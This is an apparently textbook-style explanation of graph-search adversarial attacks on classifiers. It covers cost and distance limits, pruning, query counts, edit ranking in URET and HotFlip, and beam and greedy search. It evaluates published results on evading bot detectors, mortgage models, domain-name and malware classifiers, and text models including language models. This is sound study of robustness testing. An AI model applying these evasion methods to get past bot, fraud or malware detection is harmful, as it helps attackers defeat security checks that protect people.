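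A short path can also cover a great distance. For example, suppose an image of a chessboard has one pixel per square, 0 for black and 1 for white. Rotating it by 90 degrees turns every black square white and every white square black. This single edge changes all 64 pixels by the largest possible amount, so the change has a max norm of 1 and an $L_2$ norm of 8. Four such rotations restore the original, so a path of length 4 can end at distance 0.

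In some graphs, the length of the shortest path between two inputs equals a distance between them. If an edge can change one feature to any of its other values, and every combination of values is valid, the shortest path has one edge for each feature that differs, so its length is the Hamming distance. If the edges are all the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements, and every intermediate string is allowed, the length of the shortest path is the edit distance.

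Path length doesn't match distance when edges are smaller or larger than one unit of distance, as with the one-bucket steps of the Twitter graph. Renaming a variable that occurs 30 times in a program, for example, is one edge but takes at least 30 character edits.

Two limits together can exclude an input that either would permit alone. Suppose a direct change costs $20, and a detour through an intermediate input reaches the same input in two changes for $10. Under limits of one change and $15, the direct path costs too much and the detour is too long.

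### Safe and unsafe pruning

The search can drop any path that exceeds the length or cost limit without losing a solution, because every further edge makes the path longer and adds a positive cost. Dropping paths over the cost limit would be unsafe if some edges had negative costs, for instance if the attacker could return a purchase for a refund, but the definition of the transformation graph rules those out.

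When a path reaches the length limit, the search must drop that path but not rule out the input it leads to, because a shorter path to the same input may have changes left to use. The search can do this by storing each input with the number of changes made to reach it. If both length and cost are limited, the search may have to keep two paths to the same input, because the one that costs less may leave too few changes and the shorter one may leave too little of the budget.

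Distances need more care because they can shrink again. Suppose a search may rotate an image by +10 or −8 degrees, and the result must be within 5 degrees of the original. Only a total rotation of +2 degrees fools the model. The search can get there by rotating +10 and then −8, or the other way round. But after one rotation the image is 10 or 8 degrees off, and a search that drops everything outside the limit has nothing left to expand. It reports failure although a solution was two changes away. (A program that does this should record the total angle and rotate the original once, because repeated rotation blurs the pixels.)

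The simple remedy is to apply the norm limit only to finished answers and let the search pass through nodes outside it. If there is also a path-length limit, some of those nodes are too far away to get back in time. After $i$ of $k$ changes, the remaining edges can reduce the distance by at most $(k-i)s$, so the search can safely drop a node if

$$\|x_i - x_0\| > \varepsilon + (k-i)\,s .$$

In the rotation example, $\varepsilon = 5$ and $s = 10$. With $k = 2$, the search keeps any image within 15 degrees after its first change, which includes +10 and −8. With $k = 3$, it can drop +20 and −16 after two changes, since one more change can't bring either back to within 5 degrees.

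The search doesn't need this allowance if edges can only raise numeric features, as when an attacker can buy likes but not remove them. The distance from the original then never falls, so pruning by distance is as safe as pruning by cost.

Pruning can also be harmless when the distance sometimes falls along a path. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) uses a search that drops any node whose cost from the original exceeds the attacker's budget. The search computes this cost by comparing each feature with its original value, so the cost falls whenever a path restores a feature to that value. But an edge in the graph can set one feature to any feasible value, so every row within the budget has a route from the original that changes each differing feature once, directly to its final value. The cost rises at every step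 of that route and never exceeds the budget, so an exhaustive search would still find the row, whereas the rotation by +2 degrees has no such route.

### Counting the reachable inputs

Suppose an input has $n$ positions, each with $m$ alternatives to its present value, and an edge replaces the value at one position. To make an input that differs in exactly $i$ positions, the attacker picks the positions and then an alternative for each. The number of inputs within $k$ changes, including the original, is therefore

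$$N_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} m^i .$$

If the attacker may replace characters of lfjx with other letters or digits but not insert or delete any, then $n = 4$ and $m = 35$. There are 140 names exactly one change away, 7,350 two changes away and 171,500 three changes away. Including the original, there are 178,991 names within three changes. Insertions and deletions need a different count because they alter $n$.

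Features usually have different numbers of alternatives. In that case the term $\binom{n}{i} m^i$ becomes a sum over every set of $i$ features, and each set contributes the product of its features' numbers of alternatives. The seven mortgage features have 6, 7, 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1 alternatives. Adding the products for all 21 pairs gives the familiar 185 applications at two changes, and the rest follow in the same way:

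| Number of changes | Applications exactly that far away | Applications within that many changes | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 22 | 23 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 185 | 208 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 750 | 958 | 17.8% |
| 4 | 1,555 | 2,513 | 46.7% |
| 5 | 1,706 | 4,219 | 78.5% |
| 6 | 947 | 5,166 | 96.1% |
| 7 | 210 | 5,376 | 100% |

When Eykholt and colleagues tested the mortgage classifiers, they limited beam search to two changes and simulated annealing, a randomised method, to three. Within these limits, beam search could reach 207 other applications and simulated annealing 957, so the two methods' success rates aren't strictly comparable.

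A tester could check all 5,375 alternatives to an application with one query each and learn whether any combination of values for the seven features changes the decision. The team therefore didn't need a depth limit to keep the work manageable, and the limit of two changes is better understood as part of the definition of the attack.

### Limits in money

The number of changes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort if some changes are harder than others. The seven mortgage features include the loan's duration, which an applicant can choose, and the applicant's age band and race, which they can't. A path-length limit gives changes to any of these features the same weight.

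For the Twitter bots, Kulynych and colleagues replaced the count with prices. To price an edge, they took the difference between a feature's old value and the bottom of its new bucket, and multiplied it by what an online service charged per unit. For example, if an account has 10 replies and the next bucket starts at 14, the edge costs four replies at $2 each, or $8. The prices are lower bounds because an attacker may need a value above the bottom of the bucket.

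Then they searched for the cheapest evasion of each account:

| Required confidence that the account is human | Accounts with an evasion | Lowest cost | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | $0.02 | $35.7 | $281.6 |
| 75% | 19% | $3.8 | $57.6 | $218.2 |

For the other 30% of accounts in the first row, no permitted combination of increases changed the label at any budget. It was also hard to escape detection for accounts that the classifier had labeled as bots with more than about 80% confidence.

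The averages and maximums cover only accounts that have an evasion, so the most expensive accounts may have dropped out of the second row. That would explain why the highest cost is lower for the harder goal. It also means that the increase from $35.7 to $57.6 is not the cost of extra confidence for a typical account. The classifier labelled only 41 test accounts as bots, so the two rows are based on roughly 29 and 8 accounts.

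The lowest cost, $0.02, is slightly less than the $0.025 price of one like. This may be rounding, but the program may also have underestimated costs. Two of the four priced features are averages per tweet, and raising the average by one like takes 100 likes if the account has 100 tweets. If the program multiplied the change in the average by the price of one like, as the paper's description suggests, the results are still lower bounds, but loose ones.

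Kireev and colleagues make the budget the main limit on attacks against tabular data. They argue that a norm limit is there to keep a change imperceptible, and that this has no clear meaning in a table. Nobody can say whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, but it does cost the attacker something. In their experiments the total cost is a sum over features:

$$c(x, x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i) \le \varepsilon .$$

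Each $c_i$ can be any positive cost for changing a feature, so an increase can have a higher cost than a decrease, and the total cost rises as more features are changed. Several earlier attacks and defences limited the change to each feature separately, which adds no penalty for changing all of them at once.

This sum compares only the original and final rows, so it can differ from the cost of a path. If changing one category to another costs $20 directly but $10 through a third, the change counts as $20 under a limit on $c$ and $10 under a limit on the cheapest path. The paper notes that in its model for numeric features, a direct change and a two-step change can have different costs. A tester who sets a budget therefore has to say which of the two costs it covers.

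The prices come from hypothetical scenarios. In a dataset of about 600,000 payments, the attacker could change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for about $20. In a dataset of home-loan applications, changing the hour of the application cost $0.10, a new phone number cost $10, and raising the stated income by $1 cost $1.

On the payments, a greedy search succeeded in 45% of cases with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no budget, averaged over three kinds of model. The first increase occurs because a new card costs $20, which exceeds the $10 budget. The second increase is puzzling because all three changes together cost only $20.30, so a $30 budget should already allow any combination of them. The program may have charged for every edge on the path, so that changing the card a second time would have cost another $20.

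A fixed budget also treats every success as equally valuable. An attacker with $300 to spend on each input would pay $250 to get a fraudulent payment of $200 through. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the utility of an attack as its gain $g(x)$ minus its cost, and require a profit of at least $\tau$. If the gain is the same for every version of an input, this is a cost limit that varies from one input to the next:

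$$g(x) - c(x, x') \ge \tau \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad c(x, x') \le g(x) - \tau .$$

With $\tau = 50$ dollars, the attacker may spend $150 on a payment of $200 and $1,950 on one of $2,000.

The difference was large for Twitter bots. With a budget of $1,000 per account, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, but only 22% of accounts had an evasion whose gain at least covered its cost. The second figure depends heavily on how the gain is defined. The team used the account's number of followers and subtracted the cost in dollars, which values each follower at $1. For home loans, the gain was the full loan amount, and average profits were between $400,000 and $600,000, which probably reflects the size of the loans more than the attack itself.

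Defenders rarely know an attacker's real prices, but according to Kireev and colleagues, a lower bound is enough. If no adversarial example is within the budget at prices that are too low, none is within it at the true prices. Underestimating the budget is more dangerous. The cost of a path also leaves out the cost of finding it. According to the paper, its search needs thousands of evaluations of the model. At a cent per query, 2,000 queries would add $20, the price of the payment card.

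### Limits without prices

*CaFA* derives a limit from the data instead of asking someone to set prices. The paper compares nine earlier attacks on tabular data, and only the one by Kireev and colleagues measured cost in money. Four others counted the changed features, which lets an attacker change a few features by any amount. Two used the max norm or the $L_2$ norm, which can let an attacker change every feature a little. These norms also ignore scale, so they treat a change of 2 in age the same as a change of 2 in salary.

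*CaFA* combines a limit on size with a small number of changes. It divides each change $\delta_i$ to a numeric feature by that feature's range $R_i$ and limits the largest result:

$$\max_i \left| \frac{\delta_i}{R_i} \right| \le \varepsilon .$$

The main experiments used $\varepsilon = 1/30$, which let a numerical feature change by up to 1/30 of its range. If ages in a dataset span 60 years, an age may change by up to two years. The limit doesn't apply to categories, which have no distances between them. While keeping to the limit, the attack also reduces the number of changed features by repeatedly freezing the one that contributes least and trying again. This removed up to half of the changes, and successful attacks altered 15 to 30% of features on average, or about two to four in datasets with 10 to 13 features.

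The scaled limit is only a stand-in for effort, because moving each of two features by a thirtieth of its range may not take the same effort. A test in which the researchers edited 11 real phishing pages by hand to match the attack's output gives the limit some practical support. Because the limit kept each change small, they only had to alter a few characters of a page's address, where a bigger change might have required buying a new domain. Because the number of changes was also kept low, they could often edit one kind of element, such as links, and leave the rest of the page alone.

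A graph search could also use this limit, which isn't specific to gradient attacks. If each edge can set one feature to any permitted value, the search can drop every node that exceeds the size limit or a cap on the number of changed features. It can still reach every permitted row by setting each changed feature directly to its final value, because that path never exceeds either limit.

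## How candidate changes are scored and ranked

A 12-character domain name has nearly 900 neighbours if the attacker may insert, delete or replace one character, and a search can follow only a few of them. URET chooses among them using a scoring function, which gives each node a number, and a ranking method, which orders the edges leaving a node. The ranking method either scores the nodes those edges lead to or predicts which will score well. Prediction is less accurate, but it can save hundreds of queries at every node.

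### The model's loss as a score

URET's default score is the loss:

$$\text{score}(z) = L(F(z), y) .$$

Here $F(z)$ is the model's output on the changed input $z$, and $y$ is the label the model gave the original. A higher score means the label is closer to changing. Among the neighbours of lfjx in the small graph, lajx has a loss of 0.51, fjx 0.22 and lfjz 0.11, so the search would continue from lajx. A targeted search instead looks for the lowest loss on the target label.

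Because $y$ is the model's own prediction, the search can also succeed by changing a misclassified input into one the model classifies correctly. A tester who wants to count only new errors has to start from correctly classified inputs.

The released code reverses the sign and minimises scores, according to the package's PyPI page, *Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit (for Evasion)*. But the page also defines the score as the loss for untargeted attacks and minus the loss for targeted ones. Minimising these scores would lower the loss in untargeted attacks and raise it in targeted ones, which is the opposite of what each attack needs. The page is probably wrong somewhere, so anyone adding a custom score should check the code.

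With two labels and a threshold of 50%, every neighbour that flips the label has a higher loss than every neighbour that doesn't. With three labels, a neighbour that flips the label can have a lower loss than one that doesn't. If the model's confidences are 40%, 30% and 30%, it still predicts the first label, and the loss is 0.92. If they are 48%, 52% and 0%, it predicts the second label, but the loss is only 0.73. A search can avoid this problem by checking the label before it compares losses. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on a model that answers questions, ranks candidates first by whether the answer is wrong and then by loss.

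### Distance to a target vector as a score

URET's other score uses the result of a different attack. The user first runs a method such as PGD on the feature vector to get a target vector $f$ that fools the model. The search then looks for an object whose features come close to it:

$$\text{score}(z) = -D(E(z), f) ,$$

where $E$ is the feature extractor and $D$ is a distance. Computing this score takes no query, so the search needs the model only for the goal test.

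The score loses information about the model, though. In the toy example, the gradient attack produced the target (3.1, 0.9). The names lajx, with vector (4, 1), and fjx, with vector (3, 0), are equally far from it, so they get the same score. Their losses differ, because the detector gives a vowel more than twice the weight of a character. A neighbour that already fools the model may also be far from the target, and a search that tests only its best-scoring neighbours would miss it.

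The target may also be a vector that no real object has, such as (3.1, 0.9). This can happen with categories too, which models usually receive as one-hot vectors, lists of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen value. A gradient step can turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which describes no category. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) treat a row as valid only if each one-hot vector has exactly one 1 and zeros elsewhere. Their tool repairs invalid rows by keeping the largest entry and rounding numbers that must be whole. Each feature is then valid on its own, but two features can still contradict each other.

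The problem is common because researchers have adapted many attacks on tables from attacks on images. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* counted 13 such adaptations among 19 gradient-based attacks. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) notes that HopSkipJump, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, works well on images but needs careful changes before it produces valid categories.

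The search can still succeed when the target $f$ is unreachable, because URET stops as soon as the current input fools the model, however far that input is from $f$. Until then, the score keeps favoring changes that bring the input closer to $f$.

### Estimating an edit's effect from the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to estimate the effect of every character replacement at once. Their classifier reads text directly, with each character encoded as a one-hot vector. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated rise in the loss is the difference between two slopes:

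$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(a)}} .$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give the slopes for every character at every position. Insertions and deletions count as a series of replacements, because they shift every later character in the word.

For a search that keeps $b$ nodes at each of $r$ steps, the method needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing every loss exactly takes on the order of $brL|V|$ queries, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ the size of the alphabet. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, exact computation takes 13,800 queries per node.

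The estimate can be inaccurate because it assumes that the slopes stay the same while an entry moves from 0 to 1. The toy detector has slopes if we allow fractions of a letter, because its vowel count is the sum of the one-hot entries for the five vowels (most feature extractors can't be rewritten this way). When the "f" in lfjx is replaced with an "a", the gradient estimate of the rise in loss is 0.18, but the actual rise is 0.40. The toy detector is simple enough that the ranking of replacements is still correct, but in a neural network the ranking can be wrong too.

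*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of such errors by comparing HotFlip with a version that uses the gradient only to shortlist edits and then runs the model on them. On a classifier of online comments, this version needed an average of 3.2 replacements, against 4.5 for HotFlip, although it kept only 3 nodes at each step and HotFlip kept 10. Its attacks took 2.8 times as long as HotFlip's.

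Even with these errors, HotFlip made a news-topic classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of texts. It kept 10 nodes at each step and changed at most 10% of the characters. The paper compares HotFlip with an attack that tried random character changes, so the comparison doesn't show how much less effective HotFlip is than a search that scores changes exactly.

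Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried replacing whole words in film reviews to fool a classifier, requiring each replacement to be similar in meaning and the same part of speech. They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changes, 2% of the correctly classified reviews. Ranking can't help much when the rules leave so few edges to choose from. Gradient ranking is still used for single-word edits. *One Word is Enough* (2026) applies it to models that rank search results, reports success rates of around 50%, and leaves black-box access to future work.

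### Ranking with confidence scores alone

A black-box attacker who receives confidence scores can compute the exact loss of any candidate with one query. To save queries, attacks on text often first find the word that matters most, then try replacements for it. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) compares several ways of finding that word.

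Greedy selection deletes each word in turn and picks the one whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. The film reviews in one dataset average 215 words, so this takes about 215 queries before the first change. Binary selection deletes half of the text at a time, splits the half that matters more, and repeats until it reaches a single word, which takes about 16 queries. But against DistilBERT, a small language model, binary selection took more queries overall, 484 per successful attack compared with 425. It seems to have picked worse words, since it had to change 9% of the text instead of 7%.

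The paper's best method for this model picks a sentence first and then tests the words in it. It took 362 queries, 15% fewer than greedy selection, and succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 99% for greedy selection. The paper's example of a reduction of about a quarter is relative to binary selection. Against Llama 3, a larger language model, the same method took 436 to 459 queries depending on its settings, slightly more than greedy selection's 430.

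If the system returns only a label, most neighbours get the same label and the attacker can't rank them by loss. *PivotAttack* (2026) picks the replacement that keeps the text most similar to the original. This helps preserve the meaning but doesn't measure how close the label is to changing.

Reported query counts can also be misleading. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) lowers its count of "batched" queries by sending the model up to 64 images at once. The model still evaluates every image, so batching doesn't lower the cost for an attacker who pays per image.

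### Four ways of ranking edges

URET offers four ranking methods. The computation they require is easiest to compare on the mortgage applications, where each node has 22 edges if an edge can set a feature to any other value. In these tests, URET used beam search with a width of 5, meaning it kept five nodes at each step, and a depth of 2.

Random ranking picks edges without scoring them. The search still queries the model about each node it visits to check whether the label has changed, which takes about ten queries if it visits five nodes at each step.

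Brute force follows every edge, builds the changed input and scores it. This takes 22 queries at the first step and up to $5 \times 22 = 110$ at the second, or up to 132 in total. Only 207 other applications are within two changes, so checking them all would take 75 more queries. The saving over an exhaustive check is much larger in bigger graphs. For a 12-character domain name, a width of 3 and a depth of 3, brute force takes roughly 6,200 queries, whereas there are hundreds of millions of ways to make three changes.

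The lookup table moves the scoring to a training phase. URET takes a small set of training inputs, follows every edge from each of them, and records the average score for each edge $e$:

$$\bar{w}(e) = \frac{1}{n_e} \sum_{i=1}^{n_e} \text{score}(e(x_i)) ,$$

where $e(x_i)$ is the result of applying the edge to training input $x_i$, and $n_e$ is the number of training inputs that have this edge. With 500 mortgage applications this takes 11,000 queries, or 5.5 for each of the 2,000 applications attacked later. During the attack, ranking takes no queries. But the table has one value for each edge, whatever the current input looks like. In the toy example, replacing the second letter with an "a" helps with lfjx and does nothing for a name whose second letter is already an "e". The table also averages the score after the change instead of the improvement, which flatters edges that occur mainly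 on inputs already close to changing label.

The fourth method trains a neural network, called a policy, to predict the value of each edge from the current input. Eykholt and colleagues used deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. In its standard form, training moves the predicted value $Q(z, e)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{e'} Q(z', e') ,$$

where $z'$ is the input after the change, $r$ is the reward (here the node's score), and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. An edge that achieves little alone can therefore rank highly if it prepares a better one. Ranking the edges of a node takes one run of the policy and no queries to the model under test, although training needs many.

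Deep Q-learning usually chooses among 2 to 16 actions, far fewer than the number of edges from a domain name. To help it learn, the team generated a random sequence of changes for each training input and called it the ideal sequence. Each training step took its action from this sequence, from the current policy or at random, and the policy was used more often as training went on. As the paper describes it, nothing guarantees that the ideal sequence ends at an adversarial example.

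### Results on mortgage applications

The team tested five classifiers on 1,000 approved and 1,000 rejected applications, using the loss as the score. The table gives the success rate and the average time per application, excluding training time.

| Ranking | Decision tree | Gradient-boosted trees | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38%, 0.001 s | 14%, 0.003 s | 34%, 0.002 s | 27%, 0.352 s | 36%, 0.198 s |
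| Brute force | 92%, 0.010 s | 58%, 0.044 s | 100%, 0.007 s | 100%, 1.462 s | 100%, 0.724 s |
| Lookup table | 89%, 0.002 s | 26%, 0.026 s | 69%, 0.007 s | 70%, 1.177 s | 94%, 0.369 s |
| Learned policy | 81%, 0.018 s | 52%, 0.058 s | 88%, 0.020 s | 86%, 0.042 s | 71%, 0.297 s |

Brute force had the highest success rate of the four methods on every model. The paper says the learned policy improved on the lookup table, but it did so on only three of the five models. The policy was also slower than brute force on the three fastest models, probably because running it took longer than querying them. Replacing queries with a policy saves time only when the queries are slow, as they were with the random forest.

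The learned policy also took longer paths. Brute force used an average of 1.08 changes per success on the gradient-boosted trees, so about 92% of its successes needed only one change. The policy averaged 1.74, so only about 26% of its successes used a single change. It often made two changes when one would have been enough.

The running times are only a rough guide to how many queries each method makes. On the random forest, random ranking took eight times as long as the learned policy, although it does no scoring. The lookup table took almost as long as brute force, although it should need far fewer queries. The paper explains neither result, and differences in the code may affect the times more than differences between the methods do.

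Simulated annealing fooled the decision tree in 97% of cases and brute force in 92%, but annealing was allowed three changes instead of two, which may account for the difference. On the random forest, brute force found an adversarial example within two changes for every application, while annealing found one for only 75%, even though it could use the same changes and more. Its one-second time limit probably stopped it too early. That limit is inexact because the toolkit tunes the method's settings before each run, and according to PyPI, this tuning can exceed the time budget.

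### Results on domain names and binary files

The team tested 1,000 domain names made by an algorithm and 1,000 others, using a beam width of 3 and a limit of three changes per name. Simulated annealing had the same limit. The team ran the test once with the loss as the score and once with PGD target vectors, where a name was scored by whether its features had moved in the same direction as the target.

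| Method | Loss: success | Loss: time | Target vector: success | Target vector: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23% | 0.093 s | 27% | 0.091 s |
| Brute force | 85% | 0.363 s | 56% | 22.835 s |
| Lookup table | 45% | 0.277 s | 50% | 12.415 s |
| Learned policy | 70% | 0.400 s | 43% | 0.606 s |
| Simulated annealing | 62% | 1.000 s | 26% | 1.000 s |

With the loss, the learned policy was slower than brute force and succeeded less often. Even its 70% success rate may be an overestimate, because the team trained the policy on the whole test set. The lookup table's 500 inputs came from the training data.

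Brute force, the policy and annealing did worse with the target vectors, but the lookup table did slightly better, despite the extra cap on how far each feature could move. Unreachable targets therefore probably don't fully explain the changes in success.

The time for brute force rose 63-fold, which Eykholt and colleagues attribute to less efficient paths. Longer paths can explain only a small part of this. With these settings, a search ranks the neighbours of between one and seven names: the original and up to three more at each of the next two steps. Longer searches could therefore multiply the time by at most about seven, so each candidate must also have taken much longer to process. The policy was nearly 38 times as fast as brute force here, a gap similar to that on the random forest, though it fooled the classifier less often.

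In another test, the team changed 13 of the 20 features directly, rather than through the strings, by up to 30% of their current values. Compared with the target vectors, success rose from 56% to 65% for brute force and from 26% to 52% for annealing, but fell from 50% to 42% for the lookup table and from 27% to 6% for random ranking. The paper reports this as a general rise. The team chose features that seemed likely to be achievable in a real name, but did not build the names to check.

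The last study used 93 malicious program files that a malware classifier had labelled correctly. URET produced adversarial versions of 38 of them (41%), using a learned policy, target vectors from HopSkipJump, a width of 5 and a depth of 3. The team trained the policy on 12 harmless files because malware is risky to handle. It reported no results for other ranking methods on these files, so we can't tell whether the policy helped.

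The team released models and data for the mortgage tests, so outsiders can rerun most of them. It withheld the learned policy and the material for the other two studies as proprietary.

### Learned rankings since URET

A policy learns more easily from sequences that are known to work. Gil and colleagues ran their more careful version of HotFlip until it succeeded and trained a network to imitate its edits. The network needed an average of 5.05 replacements, against 4.5 for HotFlip keeping 10 nodes, and was 39 times faster. This speedup excludes the time spent producing the 46,000 training examples, which is worthwhile only if the attacker has many inputs. In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) also train a policy that applies experience from past inputs to new ones.

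Other work gives the policy fewer choices. In *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), a separate rule picks the next word to change and the policy chooses only among its synonyms. In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025) attack images with a policy that decides how many patches to distort and how many earlier distortions to remove. They argue that the policy doesn't need to look several steps ahead because it can undo a poor choice later. They say this reduces the computation from $O(N^d)$ to $O(N)$, where $N$ is the computation needed to evaluate one level and $d$ is the number of levels. That reduction is relative to a search of the full tree, which beam search already avoids because the number of nodes it expands grows only in proportion to depth.

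A learned policy for choosing edits can still get stuck. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (2026) uses a policy to edit structured inputs and moves each edited input back to a valid one. It found that standard reinforcement learning often failed to find strong adversarial inputs and could become trapped at inputs that no small edit improved.

A language model can also propose the edits. In each round of *JevAdvBench*, a model receives the earlier candidates and their losses, then suggests 24 candidates, so the search never has to list every edge. Eleven of the benchmark's methods together used 381,284 queries, while a greedy character search alone used 633,022. The greedy search also had the largest query budget, so the totals don't show which method uses queries more efficiently.

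Brute force remains practical when there are few features to change. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) used URET to attack models that predict blood glucose, mortality and sepsis from patients' records. They changed one measurement in each dataset, such as the glucose reading, and ranked candidates by brute force, using the loss as the score, with a width of 5 and a depth of 2.

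## Greedy search and beam search

After scoring a node's neighbours, greedy search follows only the best one. Beam search follows a fixed number of the best, called the beam width, and discards the rest.

### The steps

Beam search with width $w$ and depth limit $d$ works like this:

1. Start with a beam that contains only the original input.
2. Generate every neighbour of every input in the beam.
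3. Score the neighbours. If any of them passes the goal test, return the best of those and stop.
4. Otherwise, make the $w$ best-scoring neighbours the new beam and discard everything else.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the search has made $d$ rounds, has run out of queries or has found no neighbours.

Greedy search is beam search with $w = 1$, as *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) defines it in its comparison of attacks on text. It keeps one input at a time and makes whichever change looks best at that step.

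TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on text models, uses a beam width of 8 by default. Its code closely follows the steps above. It fills each new beam only from new candidates, so the best score can get worse from one round to the next. If the search then fails, it returns the best text from the last round it scored, even if an earlier round had a better one. The code also doesn't remove duplicates, so the same text can take up two places in the beam.

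### Three rounds from lfjx

Eykholt and colleagues use lfjx.com to illustrate their graph, and their example configuration for domain names has a width of 3 and a depth of 3. Suppose the attacker may use 26 letters and 10 digits. A name of $n$ characters has $n+1$ places to insert one of 36 characters, $n$ characters to replace with one of 35 others, and $n$ characters to delete. The number of possible edits is therefore

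$$36(n+1) + 35n + n = 72n + 36 .$$

For lfjx that makes $180 + 140 + 4 = 324$ edits. They produce 320 different names, because inserting a second "l" before or after the first gives the same result, and the same is true of the other three letters.

The number of edits grows with the name, so the search scores the most candidates if it keeps making insertions:

| Round | Names expanded | Longest possible name | Edits per name | Candidates scored, at most |
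|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 characters | 324 | 324 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 characters | 396 | 1,188 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 characters | 468 | 1,404 |
| Total | | | | 2,916 |

Greedy search would score at most $324 + 396 + 468 = 1{,}188$ candidates over three edits. An exhaustive search would have to consider up to $324 \times 396 \times 468$, or about 60 million, sequences. That product assumes every edit is an insertion. Replacements and deletions produce shorter names than insertions do, and shorter names allow fewer edits, so accounting for them reduces the number to 47.7 million.

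Greedy search finishes early against the toy detector. The best first edit replaces any of the four consonants with any of the five vowels, which gives 20 names tied at a confidence of 60%. If greedy search keeps lajx, its best second edit replaces another consonant with a vowel and gives, for example, laja, at 20%. That takes 648 queries. The beam of three keeps three of the 20 tied names and uses 1,296 queries. The extra queries don't improve the result, because all three names have the feature vector (4, 1) and the detector treats them identically. This can happen in real searches too, since the best-scoring neighbours of a node are often nearly identical.

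Greedy search does well here because replacing a consonant always lowers the detector's score by 1.79, whatever else in the name has changed. The order of the edits doesn't matter, and no edit makes another more useful.

### Queries and memory

If every node has $b$ neighbours, the first round scores $b$ candidates and each later round scores $wb$. A search that runs to depth $d$ therefore takes about

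$$b + (d-1)\,wb$$

queries. This grows in proportion to the depth, whereas the number of sequences grows like $b^d$. The formula assumes that the search scores every edge. A search that uses one of the cheaper ways of ranking edges takes fewer queries.

In attacks on text, the depth often grows with the input. Suppose a text has $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each, and the attack may change each word once. Every round then offers up to $WT$ changes and there can be $W$ rounds, so Yoo and colleagues give the number of queries as on the order of $wW^2T$. A greedy search that first ranks the words and then takes them in that order needs only on the order of $WT$, because each round tries the substitutes for a single word. For 20 words with 10 substitutes each, the largest possible numbers are:

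| Search | Queries, if it never succeeds |
|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked first | 220 |
| Greedy, all words in every round | 2,100 |
| Beam of width 8 | 15,400 |
| Every combination | about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ |

Ranking the words first saves queries by also fixing their order before the search changes any of them. However, the first change may make a different word the best one to change next.

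Beam search is rarely limited by memory. Between rounds, it stores only $w$ inputs at any depth, plus the edits that led to them if the user wants the paths. During a round, it may hold all $wb$ candidates, as TextAttack does before sorting them, but a program could instead keep only the best $w$ found so far.

### What the discarded nodes can cost

A beam search never returns to a node it has discarded, though it may reach the same input again by another path. If every route to an adversarial example passes through discarded nodes, the search fails even though a solution exists. Yoo and colleagues note more generally that heuristic searches can't guarantee the best solution.

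When greedy search does succeed, its answer may cost more than necessary. Suppose that in the toy graph an insertion or replacement costs \$3, a deletion costs \$1, and a name must have at least three characters. Greedy search makes two replacements and reaches laja for \$6. Deleting the "l" and replacing the "f" costs \$4 and gives ajx, which also passes the goal test at 40%. Greedy search does score ajx in its second round, by deleting the "l" from lajx, but it returns laja because it compares only scores, not costs, and laja has the better score.

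A wider beam doesn't always fix this and can even turn a success into a failure. Suppose node A has the best score in the first round and node B the second best. With a width of 1, the search keeps A, then A's child, and finds an adversarial example in the third round. With a width of 2, it also keeps B. If B has two children that score better than A's child but don't lead to an adversarial example, they fill the beam and push out A's child, so the search fails.

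### Plateaus

Greedy search works worst when the first of two necessary changes does not affect the score. Another invented detector is 90% confident that an algorithm made a name, unless the name contains "box", in which case its confidence is 10%. Replacing the "f" with "b" and the "j" with "o" turns lfjx into lbox, but either replacement alone leaves the confidence at 90%, as does every other single edit. The search is on a plateau, a region where the score is the same in every direction.

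Of the 324 first edits, only six leave the name one edit away from containing "box". If greedy search breaks the tie at random, it has a 1 in 54 chance of picking one of these six. A beam of 32 random edits would include at least one of them about 47% of the time, and only a beam of 319 or more would be guaranteed to. On a flat plateau, a beam therefore helps only because it holds more nodes, since tied scores can't guide the choice between edits.

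Plateaus can also make the path longer. If the same detector subtracted 15 percentage points for every vowel, greedy search might insert three vowels and succeed at 45%, although lbox is only two edits away.

Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, found plateaus of this kind in tools that infer a program from a few examples. Such a tool might see that "Ada Lovelace" should become "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" should become "Grace", and conclude that the user wants the first word. The attacker changes some of the example outputs so that the tool infers a different program. In graph terms, a node is a set of examples and an edge changes the output of one example. (The attack comes before the tool has produced a program, so it resembles tampering with training data more than evading a finished classifier, but the search has the same form.)

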